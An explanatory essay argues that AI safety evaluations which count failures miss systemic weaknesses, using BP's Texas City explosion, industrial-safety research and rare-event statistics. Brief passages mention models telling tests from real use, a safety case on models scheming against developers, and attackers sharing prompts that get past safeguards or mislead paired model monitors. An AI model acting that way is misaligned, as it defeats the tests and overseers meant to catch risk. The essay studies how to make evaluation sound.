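# Do AI safety evaluations count individual failures and miss systemic ones?

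## What is the charge against AI safety evaluations?

AI safety evaluations are tests that developers, government institutes and outside researchers run to find out whether an AI system could cause harm. Many of the results are counts or rates, such as how many dangerous requests a system answered, what share of attacks on it succeeded, or how many incidents a company logged. Critics who draw on safety engineering, the discipline that studies accidents in aircraft, reactors and chemical plants, object that these figures describe individual failures, while large accidents tend to come from how equipment, people and decisions interact. For instance, injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery looked good before the explosion there in 2005. Critics make several versions of this objection, and whether it holds for AI depends on the version.

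### Models, tests and failures

A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Companies usually add instructions, content filters and a user interface before offering a model to the public. Increasingly, they also add tools that let it browse the web, run code or send email. An agent is a model that uses such tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little supervision. Engineers call the software that connects the model to its tools a scaffold or harness.

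A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system behave badly, and testers often report the share of attempts that worked. Developers publish these results in a safety report on each major model, usually called a "model card" or "system card". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among the developers whose cards include tests for dangerous capabilities.

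An enumerable failure is a single bad event that someone can recognise and count. For example, a tester might ask a bank's AI customer-service agent how to forge a signature. If the agent explains how, the tester adds one to the count of harmful answers.

A systemic weakness is a fault in how parts, people and decisions fit together, and it may exist before any part has failed. It can be architectural, in the technical set-up around the model. For example, a bank's agent might read customers' email through an account that can also approve payments, because this was quicker to install. It can also be organisational. An engineer might notice the shared account and report it to a team whose bonus depends on the launch date, where nobody is responsible for handling the report. Meanwhile, the model may have passed every test. On the technical side, *AI Safety* (2026) similarly distinguishes faults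 in how a model interprets and pursues a goal from weaknesses in the scaffold, infrastructure, permissions and oversight through which it acts.

The word "systemic" has a different meaning in the EU's AI Act, where a "systemic risk" is a large-scale risk that arises from the most capable general-purpose models and could spread through the European market or society. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for effects on jobs and human autonomy. A systemic weakness, in the sense used here, can be small and local, like the bank's shared account, which would not count as a systemic risk under the Act.

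### Safety as a property of the whole

Most of the critics take their central argument from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analysing hazards, explains the argument using the example of weight. An engineer can find the weight of a complicated object by weighing its parts and adding up the results, because each part weighs the same on its own as it does in the object. Other properties can be worked out this way only if the parts operate independently, behave the same in isolation as in the whole, and do not affect one another through feedback or other indirect routes. These conditions often fail in systems that contain a lot of software. Safety is then an emergent property, meaning that it comes from the relationships among the parts and no part has it by itself.

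Leveson and Thomas give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example of an accident in which no component failed, since each satisfied its requirements. The spacecraft's software was meant to shut down the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled a landing. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals. Engineers could have expected this noise, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software was not supposed to be running at that stage of the descent, but its developers had it start early to even out the load on the processor. It registered the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

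*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the same pattern at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded in 2014. An automatic device closed the line to the flare, the stack that burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it. The protective devices worked as designed, but the design was flawed. Leveson says that interactions among working parts cause a growing share of accidents.

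Her method depends on distinguishing hazards from losses. A loss is damage to something that people value, such as a life, a building or confidential data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. If a plant releases toxic gas while the wind is blowing away from the town, there is a hazard but no loss. The bank's agent is in a hazardous state whenever an email could cause it to approve a payment, but the bank counts no losses until somebody sends that email.

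### Who makes the charge

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that responsible design requires testing models for bias, safety and alignment, but that the results are properties of a component and cannot establish safety on their own. Their title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book in which Ralph Nader attacked carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into classes. They identify six conditions that recur in disasters such as Challenger, Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These are poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant haste, a culture that suppresses bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and the shifting of responsibility onto operators and users. They find all six in AI development, where they see "benchmarks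 treated as safety". They also question the value of a red-team audit if a company's leaders ship the product after it fails, a problem with who makes the decision that a better test would not fix.

Kroll and colleagues rely mainly on historical evidence. Investigators have documented the industrial disasters in depth, and the paper adds some cases involving automation or technology companies, such as the 2018 collision in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Their account of how AI developers behave is more general. They mention safety reviewers who lack the power to stop a release, for instance, but do not establish which companies this applies to. The paper makes its proposed mechanism plausible but does not show how common it is.

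In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a policy brief from Delft University of Technology, Dobbe (2025) argues that AI safety evaluations confuse safety with reliability. He was responding to the first International AI Safety Report, published the week before by 96 experts, which defined the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe replies that a reliable component can be dangerous, because face recognition is more useful to a persecutor when it is accurate. An unreliable component can also be part of a safe system. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but planes can still fly safely because crews receive fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, since nobody can judge a model's safety without knowing the system around it. This conclusion goes further than his argument requires, because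 a tester who cannot certify a model as safe may still learn a good deal about how much risk it would add in many different settings.

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, make the narrower complaint that evaluators will miss cumulative effects if they assess each component of an AI product separately. The components often come from several companies, and effects that look minor in one can build up from one component to the next. Audits of whole systems are uncommon in the AI industry, as are audits of how companies organise their safety work.

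### Three claims of rising strength

The mildest claim in this literature is that evaluations mostly count model failures. A survey of existing tests can settle this by showing whether most of them score a model's individual outputs, or whether developers and evaluators give comparable attention to permissions, monitoring, staffing and the handling of warnings.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. They found that 81% test only for known risks that the designers defined in advance, 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates, and 68% look at a single exchange with the model. They coded the benchmarks by hand and advise readers to treat the exact figures as indicative, but all three are clear majorities. The survey cannot show how much benchmarks matter inside companies. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues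 (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Those working in industry said that their own evaluations did not use published benchmarks and drew on red teaming, user logs and user feedback. Evaluators can also reduce these sources to counts of bad outputs, though reading the logs for patterns can reveal more than a count.

A stronger claim is that a low count of failures is weak evidence about systemic weakness. This claim is about what people can infer from the counts, so it could be true even if everyone ignored them. Cases where counts were low while a serious weakness was already present would support it. Data on many organisations would be better evidence, because a researcher who studies only disasters will always find weaknesses and will miss the companies that had both low counts and sound safeguards. The claim would be wrong if organisations with fewer small failures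 also had better safeguards and fewer catastrophes.

Leveson offers a parallel from the process industries, where companies commonly track leaks as a warning sign. She judges that leaks would not have revealed the growing danger before the major process accidents of recent decades. Kroll and colleagues add that the absence of problems does not prove that all is well, even though a problem that occurs does prove that something is wrong. Neither argument establishes how weak the evidence from a low count is, and weak evidence may still be worth having.

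The strongest claim is that a low failure count reassures people, so they stop looking for systemic weaknesses. Testing this requires evidence about decisions. Internal messages or budgets might show that managers cited good scores when they cut or postponed other checks, or reviewers in an experiment might search a design less thoroughly after seeing a good score. Evidence that decision-makers know the limits of the scores and discount them would count against the claim.

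So far the support is thin. Yu and colleagues infer that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security and distract from systemic risks, but they studied benchmarks, not the people who read them. One person Li and colleagues interviewed feared the same effect, and another saw published safety benchmarks partly as public relations, a way for a company to say that its product is fine. The interviews also provide evidence against the effect, because benchmarks are unlikely to mislead practitioners who distrust them and do not use them. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who worked with benchmarks generally knew their shortcomings. Five interviews cannot establish how widespread either attitude is. Published scores may reassure customers and officials more than they reassure engineers.

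Kroll and colleagues themselves describe a case in which counting helped. Large internet companies practise "site reliability engineering", in which a team agrees in advance on an "error budget", the amount of downtime a service may have. Once the service has used up that budget, it becomes acceptable to delay new features despite the cost. Downtime can be counted just as injuries can. The limit works because senior managers committed to it beforehand and because reliability is in the company's commercial interest. So counting does not have to draw attention away from the organisation, and much depends on what decision the count leads to.

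### The reply that parts come first

The critics agree that nobody should trust a system whose components are untested, so this defence of model testing doesn't answer their charge. Kroll and colleagues call component testing necessary but insufficient, and Neumann and Singh want audits of whole systems to complement tests of models.

A better version starts from tests of dangerous capabilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails such a test is probably safe as far as that danger goes, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. If a model knows too little biology to help anyone make a weapon, loose permissions and careless managers cannot make it useful for that. For this one danger, testing the model alone comes close to showing whether the whole system is safe.

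The argument works only if the tested model matches what people will use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of deployed systems, found that a model's output changes with the mode of interaction and with access to web search. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies a similar standard to Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning covertly working against its developers. The reviewers hold that even an argument of this kind must define the system it covers, including the scaffold, the tools and the operating environment. They say it must also state which changes would require a new assessment, because otherwise a change to the system could invalidate the argument without anyone noticing.

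Progress in AI also removes the basis for arguing that a model is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The case for those models' safety now depends on the safeguards and on the people who maintain them and respond when they fail. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes a model's failure on a capability test weaker evidence of inability than it used to be.

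## How did good injury figures hide failing process safety?

Much of the evidence that a system can have few recorded failures and still have a serious weakness comes from the oil and chemical industries. Engineers there use "personal safety" to mean protecting individual workers from common hazards such as falls, and "process safety" to mean preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases caused by the industrial process itself. At its Texas City refinery, BP measured personal safety closely and took the good results as a sign that process safety was in order too.

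### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's largest refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reconstructed the accident in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) from 370 interviews, more than 30,000 documents and the plant's computer records.

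The accident began in a 52-metre distillation tower that separated lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Workers were restarting it after a month of maintenance. The night crew pumped in some liquid and stopped, and the day crew resumed shortly before 10 a.m. The written procedure was to let liquid flow out to storage while more flowed in. After a muddled exchange about which storage tanks were full, the day operator thought he had been told to keep the heavy product out of storage, and he closed the outlet valve. For more than three hours, liquid went into the tower and almost none came out.

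The tower's level gauge covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. Operators routinely filled the tower higher than the procedure allowed, because the level tended to drop during a start-up and a loss of flow could damage the furnace. Once the liquid had covered the gauge, the reading depended on the liquid's density rather than its level, and the density fell as the tower heated up. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid level was 48 metres, but the control-room display showed 2.4 metres and falling.

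Other safeguards had failed. One high-level alarm had sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but a second, independent alarm never sounded. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for years because of residue. Workers had reported faults in the level instrument, the sight glass and a pressure control valve before the start-up. Supervisors decided there was too little time to repair the level instrument. One of them stopped technicians from finishing their checks of the critical alarms, then initialled the form to show that the checks were complete. The operators were probably exhausted after at least 29 days in a row of 12-hour shifts. The only supervisor with experience of the unit left at 10:47 a.m. for a family emergency, and nobody replaced him.

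At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran down its side, and the added pressure opened three relief valves. They discharged into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a tall stack open to the air. The drum was a 1950s design that neither Amoco nor BP had ever connected to a flare, which would have burned the vapour off safely. The drum's alarm also failed. Liquid shot out of the stack, evaporated and formed a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

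All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, the closest of which stood 37 metres from the drum. None of them was involved in the start-up. BP's restart procedure included a safety review in which managers had to confirm that they had moved non-essential people away. Nobody carried out the review, because the coordinator responsible did not know it applied. Staff had also marked the hazard analysis for the trailers' location as complete without seriously analysing the hazard.

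### Earlier releases, deaths and budget cuts

The Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same drum, several of which formed vapour clouds near the ground. In May 1995, for instance, a vent valve stayed open by mistake for more than 20 hours, and the unit's logbook has an entry about vapour "pouring out" of the drum. Company staff investigated only two of the eight releases as safety incidents, and three appeared in no company database. An inquiry into two releases in February 1994 led to nine recommended actions, including two reviews of the blowdown system that nobody signed off as complete.

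There had also been warning signs at the tower. In 15 of the previous 19 start-ups, the liquid had risen above the range of the level instrument, and in eight of those it stayed there for more than an hour. It never rose as high as it did on the day of the explosion. Operators did not report these events, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

The refinery's owners had several chances to replace the drum with something safer. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe in 1992 but withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 1997 Amoco replaced the drum with similar equipment, although its own standards called for a safer system, such as a flare, whenever it made a major modification. BP's engineers proposed a flare connection in 2002, but the company chose a cheaper option.

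An internal BP analysis found that capital spending at the Texas City refinery fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, and that maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. The head of one refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target, with cuts that included inspection staff, maintenance, fire drills and training courses. Its central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% reduction in the 2005 budget, and the Texas City manager got less than half of it reversed.

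Accidents had killed 23 workers at the site in the 30 years before the explosion, three of them in 2004. That November, managers showed supervisors photographs of the dead, along with a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work". A business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the refinery would probably kill someone in the next 12 to 18 months.

### A good injury rate

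BP's main safety figure was the recordable injury rate, which is the number of work-related injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year. A full-time year counts as 2,000 hours, so the calculation is:

injury rate = recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

OSHA leaves deaths out of this rate. BP included them but counted a death the same as an injury. For a workforce of 1,800, roughly the number of BP employees at Texas City, one death raises the rate by about 0.06, as much as one cut that needs stitches. A site's rate could therefore improve in a year when three people died.

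Before the explosion, Texas City's injury rate was one-third of the industry average. In July 2004 its managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining and marketing business, but presented no plan to address the decline in process safety. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". Yet incidents in which material escaped from the equipment meant to contain it had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

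Pay also depended on the injury rate. Under the refinery's bonus plan, cost measures determined half of the bonus and safety determined a tenth. In 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate. Managers' individual contracts also included deaths, days lost to injury and vehicle accidents, but had no measure of process safety.

Some evidence suggests that these incentives changed what people did. The refinery's completion rate for overdue or planned process-safety actions, such as fixes recommended after an audit, fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety pointed out that the decline followed the removal of this measure from the bonus formula in 2003. The timing fits his explanation, though the refinery was also short of money and staff in those years.

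After three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, Britain's safety regulator concluded that injury figures did not reliably indicate the risk of a major accident and that BP needed separate measures of process safety. BP's executives circulated the lessons but did not make sure that the refineries applied them.

At the Chemical Safety Board's urging, BP also paid for an independent inquiry into its five US refineries. Former Secretary of State James Baker chaired the inquiry, known as the Baker Panel, and Leveson was a member. The panel found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, giving the company false confidence (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). It found serious process-safety problems at all five refineries, which makes it harder to blame the failure on one badly run site. It also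 warned that a long period without a process accident can make people complacent.

### What injury rates measure

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, explains BP's mistake in *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009). Most workplace injuries and deaths come from hazards such as falls, trips, electrocutions and vehicle accidents, which may have little to do with what a plant produces. Injury statistics therefore mainly reflect how well a company manages those hazards. Explosions are so rare that they add almost nothing to the figures in an ordinary year.

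The two kinds of accident need different safeguards. Harnesses, handrails and seat belts reduce injuries from falls and crashes, but they do nothing to stop a tower from overflowing. Preventing an overflow takes working level instruments, tested alarms and a safe place for the liquid to go. In 2004, Texas City expanded a programme in which staff watched one another work and commented on unsafe behaviour, and they recorded 48,000 observations that year. The programme may well have prevented injuries, but it did not usually examine equipment or management decisions. Workers told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not concerned enough about a catastrophe.

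Hopkins notes that nobody in the airline industry would measure flight safety by the rate at which staff lose working time to injuries. An airline could halve back injuries among its baggage handlers, for example, without making any flight safer.

Companies may have taken good injury figures as a sign of good process safety because of a diagram from the 1930s. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, drew a triangle with a few serious injuries at the top and many minor ones below. Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who argues that many readers wrongly took this to mean that minor accidents are precursors of major ones. On that reading, preventing sprained ankles would also prevent explosions. Minor accidents can be precursors of major ones only where both have the same causes, as when a worker trips on a walkway from which someone else might later fall to his death.

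This criticism is about the choice of what to count, and Hopkins does not object to counting itself. The Baker Panel recommended that BP track a combined total of fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries. Texas City had several hundred leaks a year, enough to show a trend. Texas City only partly supports Leveson's doubts about leaks as a warning sign. The rise in leaks was a reason to worry about the plant's condition, but a site-wide total could not have directed anyone to the blowdown drum or the trailers beside it.

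### How the regulator chose its inspections

OSHA made a similar mistake. In 1989, an explosion at a Phillips 66 chemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. In its report to the President the following year, OSHA acknowledged that petrochemical companies had fewer recorded accidents than the rest of manufacturing, and it promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing where to inspect. The Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA nevertheless concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates. During the 1990s, the agency began collecting injury data for individual sites. This helped it direct its general inspections, but probably also increased the influence of injury rates on its priorities.

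OSHA had a special type of inspection for process safety, in which a trained team could spend weeks or months at a plant. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal inspectors did no planned inspections of this type at any oil refinery. They made one planned process-safety visit to Texas City in 1998, under a local programme, and otherwise came mostly in response to deaths and complaints. After the explosion, they found 301 violations that they classed as wilful and egregious, and BP paid a $21 million fine, OSHA's largest until then.

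OSHA's focus on injury rates was one problem, and another was that it had few people who could inspect process safety. One of its officials said the only fully trained and experienced team in the country was three or four inspectors in Houston. Better targeting would have put Texas City nearer the top of the inspection list, but a team that small could have visited only a few plants each year.

Seven years after the explosion, OSHA still based its inspection priorities and its main safety award mostly on injury rates, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Using Performance Indicators to Drive Improvement* (2012), a presentation to a public hearing. The presentation also mentions the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where an explosion killed seven people in 2010. A trade association had been planning to give the refinery a safety award a few weeks later.

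### Longford and Deepwater Horizon

In September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and cut off most of the gas supply to the state of Victoria for about two weeks. A heat exchanger had become so cold that its steel turned brittle, and it broke when operators sent hot oil through it again. Hopkins, who wrote a book about the accident, describes the plant's record on lost-time injuries, those serious enough to keep someone off work, as impeccable, but says the plant managed its major hazards poorly. The plant had had an earlier incident involving unusually low temperatures, which the company did not treat as a warning.

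On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon, Transocean's drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to praise the crew for seven years without a lost-time injury. During the visit, the crew misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. That evening, oil and gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The injury record was accurate, but it was not evidence that the well was sealed. The visit does not prove that anyone used the record to judge the state of the well, so the case is weaker evidence of misplaced confidence than Texas City.

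### A comparison across 1,086 sites

These cases all come from sites that had a disaster, so they cannot show how injury rates relate to major accidents in general.

In *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) asked whether a low injury rate was sufficient, or at least necessary, for a low risk of chemical accidents. One of the researchers, Isadore Rosenthal, also sat on the Baker Panel. US companies that store large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must report their accidents to the Environmental Protection Agency, while OSHA collects injury and illness records from many workplaces. The researchers matched the two sets of records by name and address for 1,086 sites, covering 1996 to 2000.

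Sites that had reported a serious chemical accident had a lower average rate of injuries and illnesses than other sites, at 2.62 per 100 workers a year compared with 3.46. An accident counted as serious if it caused a death, an evacuation, environmental harm or at least $100,000 of damage, or if it forced people to shelter indoors. The difference in rates was probably due to the kinds of plant involved. Poultry processors injure many workers but hold relatively small amounts of dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have lower injury rates but hold far more material that can burn or explode.

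To allow for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each site a hazard score based on its chemicals. For each chemical they divided the largest amount on site by the amount at which federal reporting rules apply, and then took the logarithm to base 2:

hazard score = sum over all chemicals of log₂(largest amount on site ÷ reporting threshold)

A chemical stored at four times its threshold adds 2 to the score, and each further doubling adds 1. More dangerous chemicals have lower thresholds, so a small stock of a very toxic gas can add as much to the score as a large stock of a less dangerous chemical.

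After this adjustment, the researchers found no statistically significant relationship between injury rates and either chemical accidents that injured someone or accidents with the more serious consequences listed above. Sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year seemed somewhat more likely to have had a chemical accident that injured someone, but a pattern at least this strong would appear about one time in seven even if there were no real relationship. Separate analyses of food processors and chemical manufacturers gave similarly uncertain results.

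The researchers concluded that the data did not support the idea that a low injury rate is sufficient for a low risk of accidents, and gave only limited support to the idea that it is necessary. A very high injury rate may therefore be a bad sign, but a low one does not show that the risk of accidents is low.

The study could easily have missed a modest relationship, because only 95 of the sites had reported an accident with injuries and only 53 had reported one with the other consequences. Most of these accidents were also much smaller than the one at Texas City. An accident that injured a worker would normally have appeared in both sets of records, which should have made the two measures look more closely related than they were, but the study still found little connection.

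### Irrelevant or misleading?

The evidence suggests that a low injury rate is very weak evidence about the risk of an explosion. It does not suggest that a low rate is itself a danger sign, since the link between few injuries and more accidents disappeared once Elliott and colleagues allowed for the hazards at each site. In their data, plants that held enough chemicals to explode tended to have low injury rates anyway, which helps explain why investigators so often find good injury records after an explosion. This cannot be the whole explanation for Texas City, whose rate was low even for its industry.

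Injury rates can mislead people who wrongly believe they measure process safety, and there is direct evidence that this happened at Texas City. BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining told the Chemical Safety Board that senior executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because injury rates had improved. This is evidence for the claim that low counts stop people from looking for deeper problems, but it is one executive's explanation after a disaster, and cost may also have influenced the decision.

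Some people recognized the danger despite the good injury rate. In late 2004 the refinery's manager commissioned a survey of its safety culture, and the consultants reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". In February 2005 the refinery's safety manager wrote that he believed the site was "on the verge of something bigger happening". Senior executives heard the survey's main findings that same month, along with details of the three deaths in 2004 and the backlog of process-safety work, but the good injury figures gave them a reason to wait.

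Amoco had been cutting maintenance since the early 1990s, well before BP introduced its bonus plan, so the injury rate did not cause the plant to decay. But it made the decay easier to tolerate, because managers could point to an improving safety record. The refinery also counted leaks, which had no effect on anyone's bonus, and their number was rising over the same period.

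## Why can a low failure count say little about a rare disaster?

Texas City's managers could see a trend in leaks but not in explosions as large as the one in 2005, because a refinery can run for decades without one. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins argues that a count can measure safety only if the events happen often enough in the period of interest to form a rate. If years can pass without an event, a year without one does not show good management, and a single accident does not show that safety has got worse. BP's internal report on the explosion made a similar point and recommended tracking more frequent events.

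### Sites and industries

The usefulness of a rate also depends on how many sites it covers, which Hopkins calls the "zoom effect". A regulator can calculate a useful death rate for a whole industry, and a very large company may be able to do so for itself. But a single site may go many years without a death, so its death rate is uninformative.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 plants, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic explosion in any year. The industry will have about one explosion a year, so over a decade or two a regulator could notice a large change in that rate. But any one plant has a 97% chance of going 30 years without an explosion, and a plant ten times as dangerous would still have a 74% chance.

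A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone at first thought the plant was equally likely to be ordinary or ten times as dangerous. After 30 clean years, they should still think there is a 43% chance that it is the more dangerous kind.

### How much injury rates vary by chance

Injuries are far more common than explosions, but one site's count is often still too small to be precise. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which applies when events happen independently and at a constant average rate. If the average is λ events per year, the probability of exactly k events in a year is:

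P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

A site where 500 full-time employees work a million hours in a year and suffer five recordable injuries has a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from about 0.3 to 2.3. A site that averages five injuries a year will have two or fewer in about one year in eight, and eight or more about as often. Its reported rate could fall from 1.6 to 0.4 by chance, and a manager whose bonus depended on the rate would be paid for the drop even though no one was working more safely.

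In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues examined the same problem using 15 years of monthly records from ten companies with construction operations. TRIR is the "total recordable incident rate", the measure that BP used. They fitted a model to each company's past rates and checked how well it predicted later ones. They concluded that 96 to 98% of the variation was random, and that past rates predicted later ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They calculated that a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year, to justify reporting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place.

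The 96 to 98% figure needs some caution because monthly rates are noisier than yearly ones, so the random share depends partly on the period chosen. The researchers also give the total as 3.26 trillion hours, which would mean that ten companies had more than 100 million full-time employees between them, so the data or its description probably contains an error. The Poisson calculation does not rely on these records, and it is enough to show that small changes at one site mean little. Hallowell and colleagues also found no association between injury rates and deaths, but deaths are so rare that the researchers could have missed a modest association.

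### What a clean test record rules out

When a count is zero, a simple formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

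(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call the formula the "rule of three". The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The formula works well when n is above about 30.

Suppose testers send 10,000 requests to an AI model and get no harmful answers. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, though this is an upper limit and the rate could also be zero. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion requests a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure in a billion, testers would need to send three billion requests and get no harmful answers.

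Even this limit holds only if the trials are independent and the probability of failure stays constant, according to O'Reilly's textbook *Statistics for Business*. AI tests can easily break the first condition. If the 10,000 requests are 100 requests each reworded 100 times, and the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together, the testers have something closer to 100 independent trials. The upper bound for 100 trials is 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million uses.

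The testers must also recognise a failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If an automated grader misses half of the model's harmful answers, the bound for the original 10,000 tests doubles to 600 in a million.

The largest problem comes when tests do not resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind that the testers never tried, such as very long conversations in a language that none of them speaks. The tests limit the failure rate for the other 99%, but the model might fail on every request of the untested kind. The upper bound for all use is then:

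0.99 × 0.0003 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0103

This bound is about 10,300 failures per million uses, more than 30 times the original figure. Even after a million more tests of the old kind with no failures, it would still be about 1%.

A low failure count reveals even less when there are attackers, because they choose requests that are likely to work. Once one of them finds a request that gets past a model's safeguards, others can copy it. The failure rate then depends on how many people use that request, which nobody can work out from a random sample of earlier traffic.

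### Safeguards that fail together

A developer might reply that a single harmful answer rarely causes a disaster, because several safeguards would have to fail at the same time. Suppose a system has two safeguards, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If they fail independently, both will fail together once in every 10,000 times.

Common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason, changes this result a great deal. Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables both. The probability that both fail is then roughly:

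(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The safeguards now fail together about once in 900 occasions, more than ten times as often as before. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce this only to about once in 1,000, whereas three independent safeguards would fail together once in a million.

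The shared cause may be a budget cut, a common power supply or a mistaken assumption in the design. At Texas City, several instruments on the tower were faulty at once after supervisors had put off repairs. An AI company might use copies of the same model to screen incoming requests and to check the answers. Wording that misleads one copy may well mislead the other.

Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal this, because each would fail once in 100 tests whether or not they shared a cause. Testers would have to challenge both at once, and would need about 2,800 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one joint failure. Looking for what the safeguards have in common may be quicker.

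### When small accidents foretell large ones

When disasters are too rare to count, an organisation can count smaller events instead, provided they are related to the disasters. Heinrich's triangle seemed to establish such a relationship, with 300 accidents without injury and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. Researchers cannot check these numbers because Heinrich's original data no longer exist.

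Even if the ratio of minor to major accidents is correct, minor accidents are not precursors of major ones that have different causes. *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents* (Hale, 2001) calls the belief that companies can prevent major accidents by studying minor ones "only partly true".

*Beyond the Safety Triangle*, Dunlop's 2013 article about Hale's argument, repeats Hale's example of an object falling from a crane. The object may kill someone, graze them or miss them. The cause is the same each time and the outcome depends on chance, so these near misses are good evidence about the risk of deaths from falling objects, but they are not evidence about the risk of a chemical explosion.

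US workplace figures loosely fit this pattern. According to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, the recordable injury rate fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, but 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. The comparison is rough because the number of deaths also depends on how many people were working.

Mining provides better evidence, some of which supports Heinrich. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) tested whether less serious events at a mine predicted a fatal accident there the next year, using records from 27,466 American mines between 2000 and 2012. With an adjustment for hours worked, each additional permanently disabling injury raised the probability of a fatal accident by 37%, and each additional near miss by 2%. For less severe injuries, the increase was about 1% and not statistically significant, but it was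 10 to 19% without the adjustment. The researchers think the adjustment may hide a real effect, since mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind.

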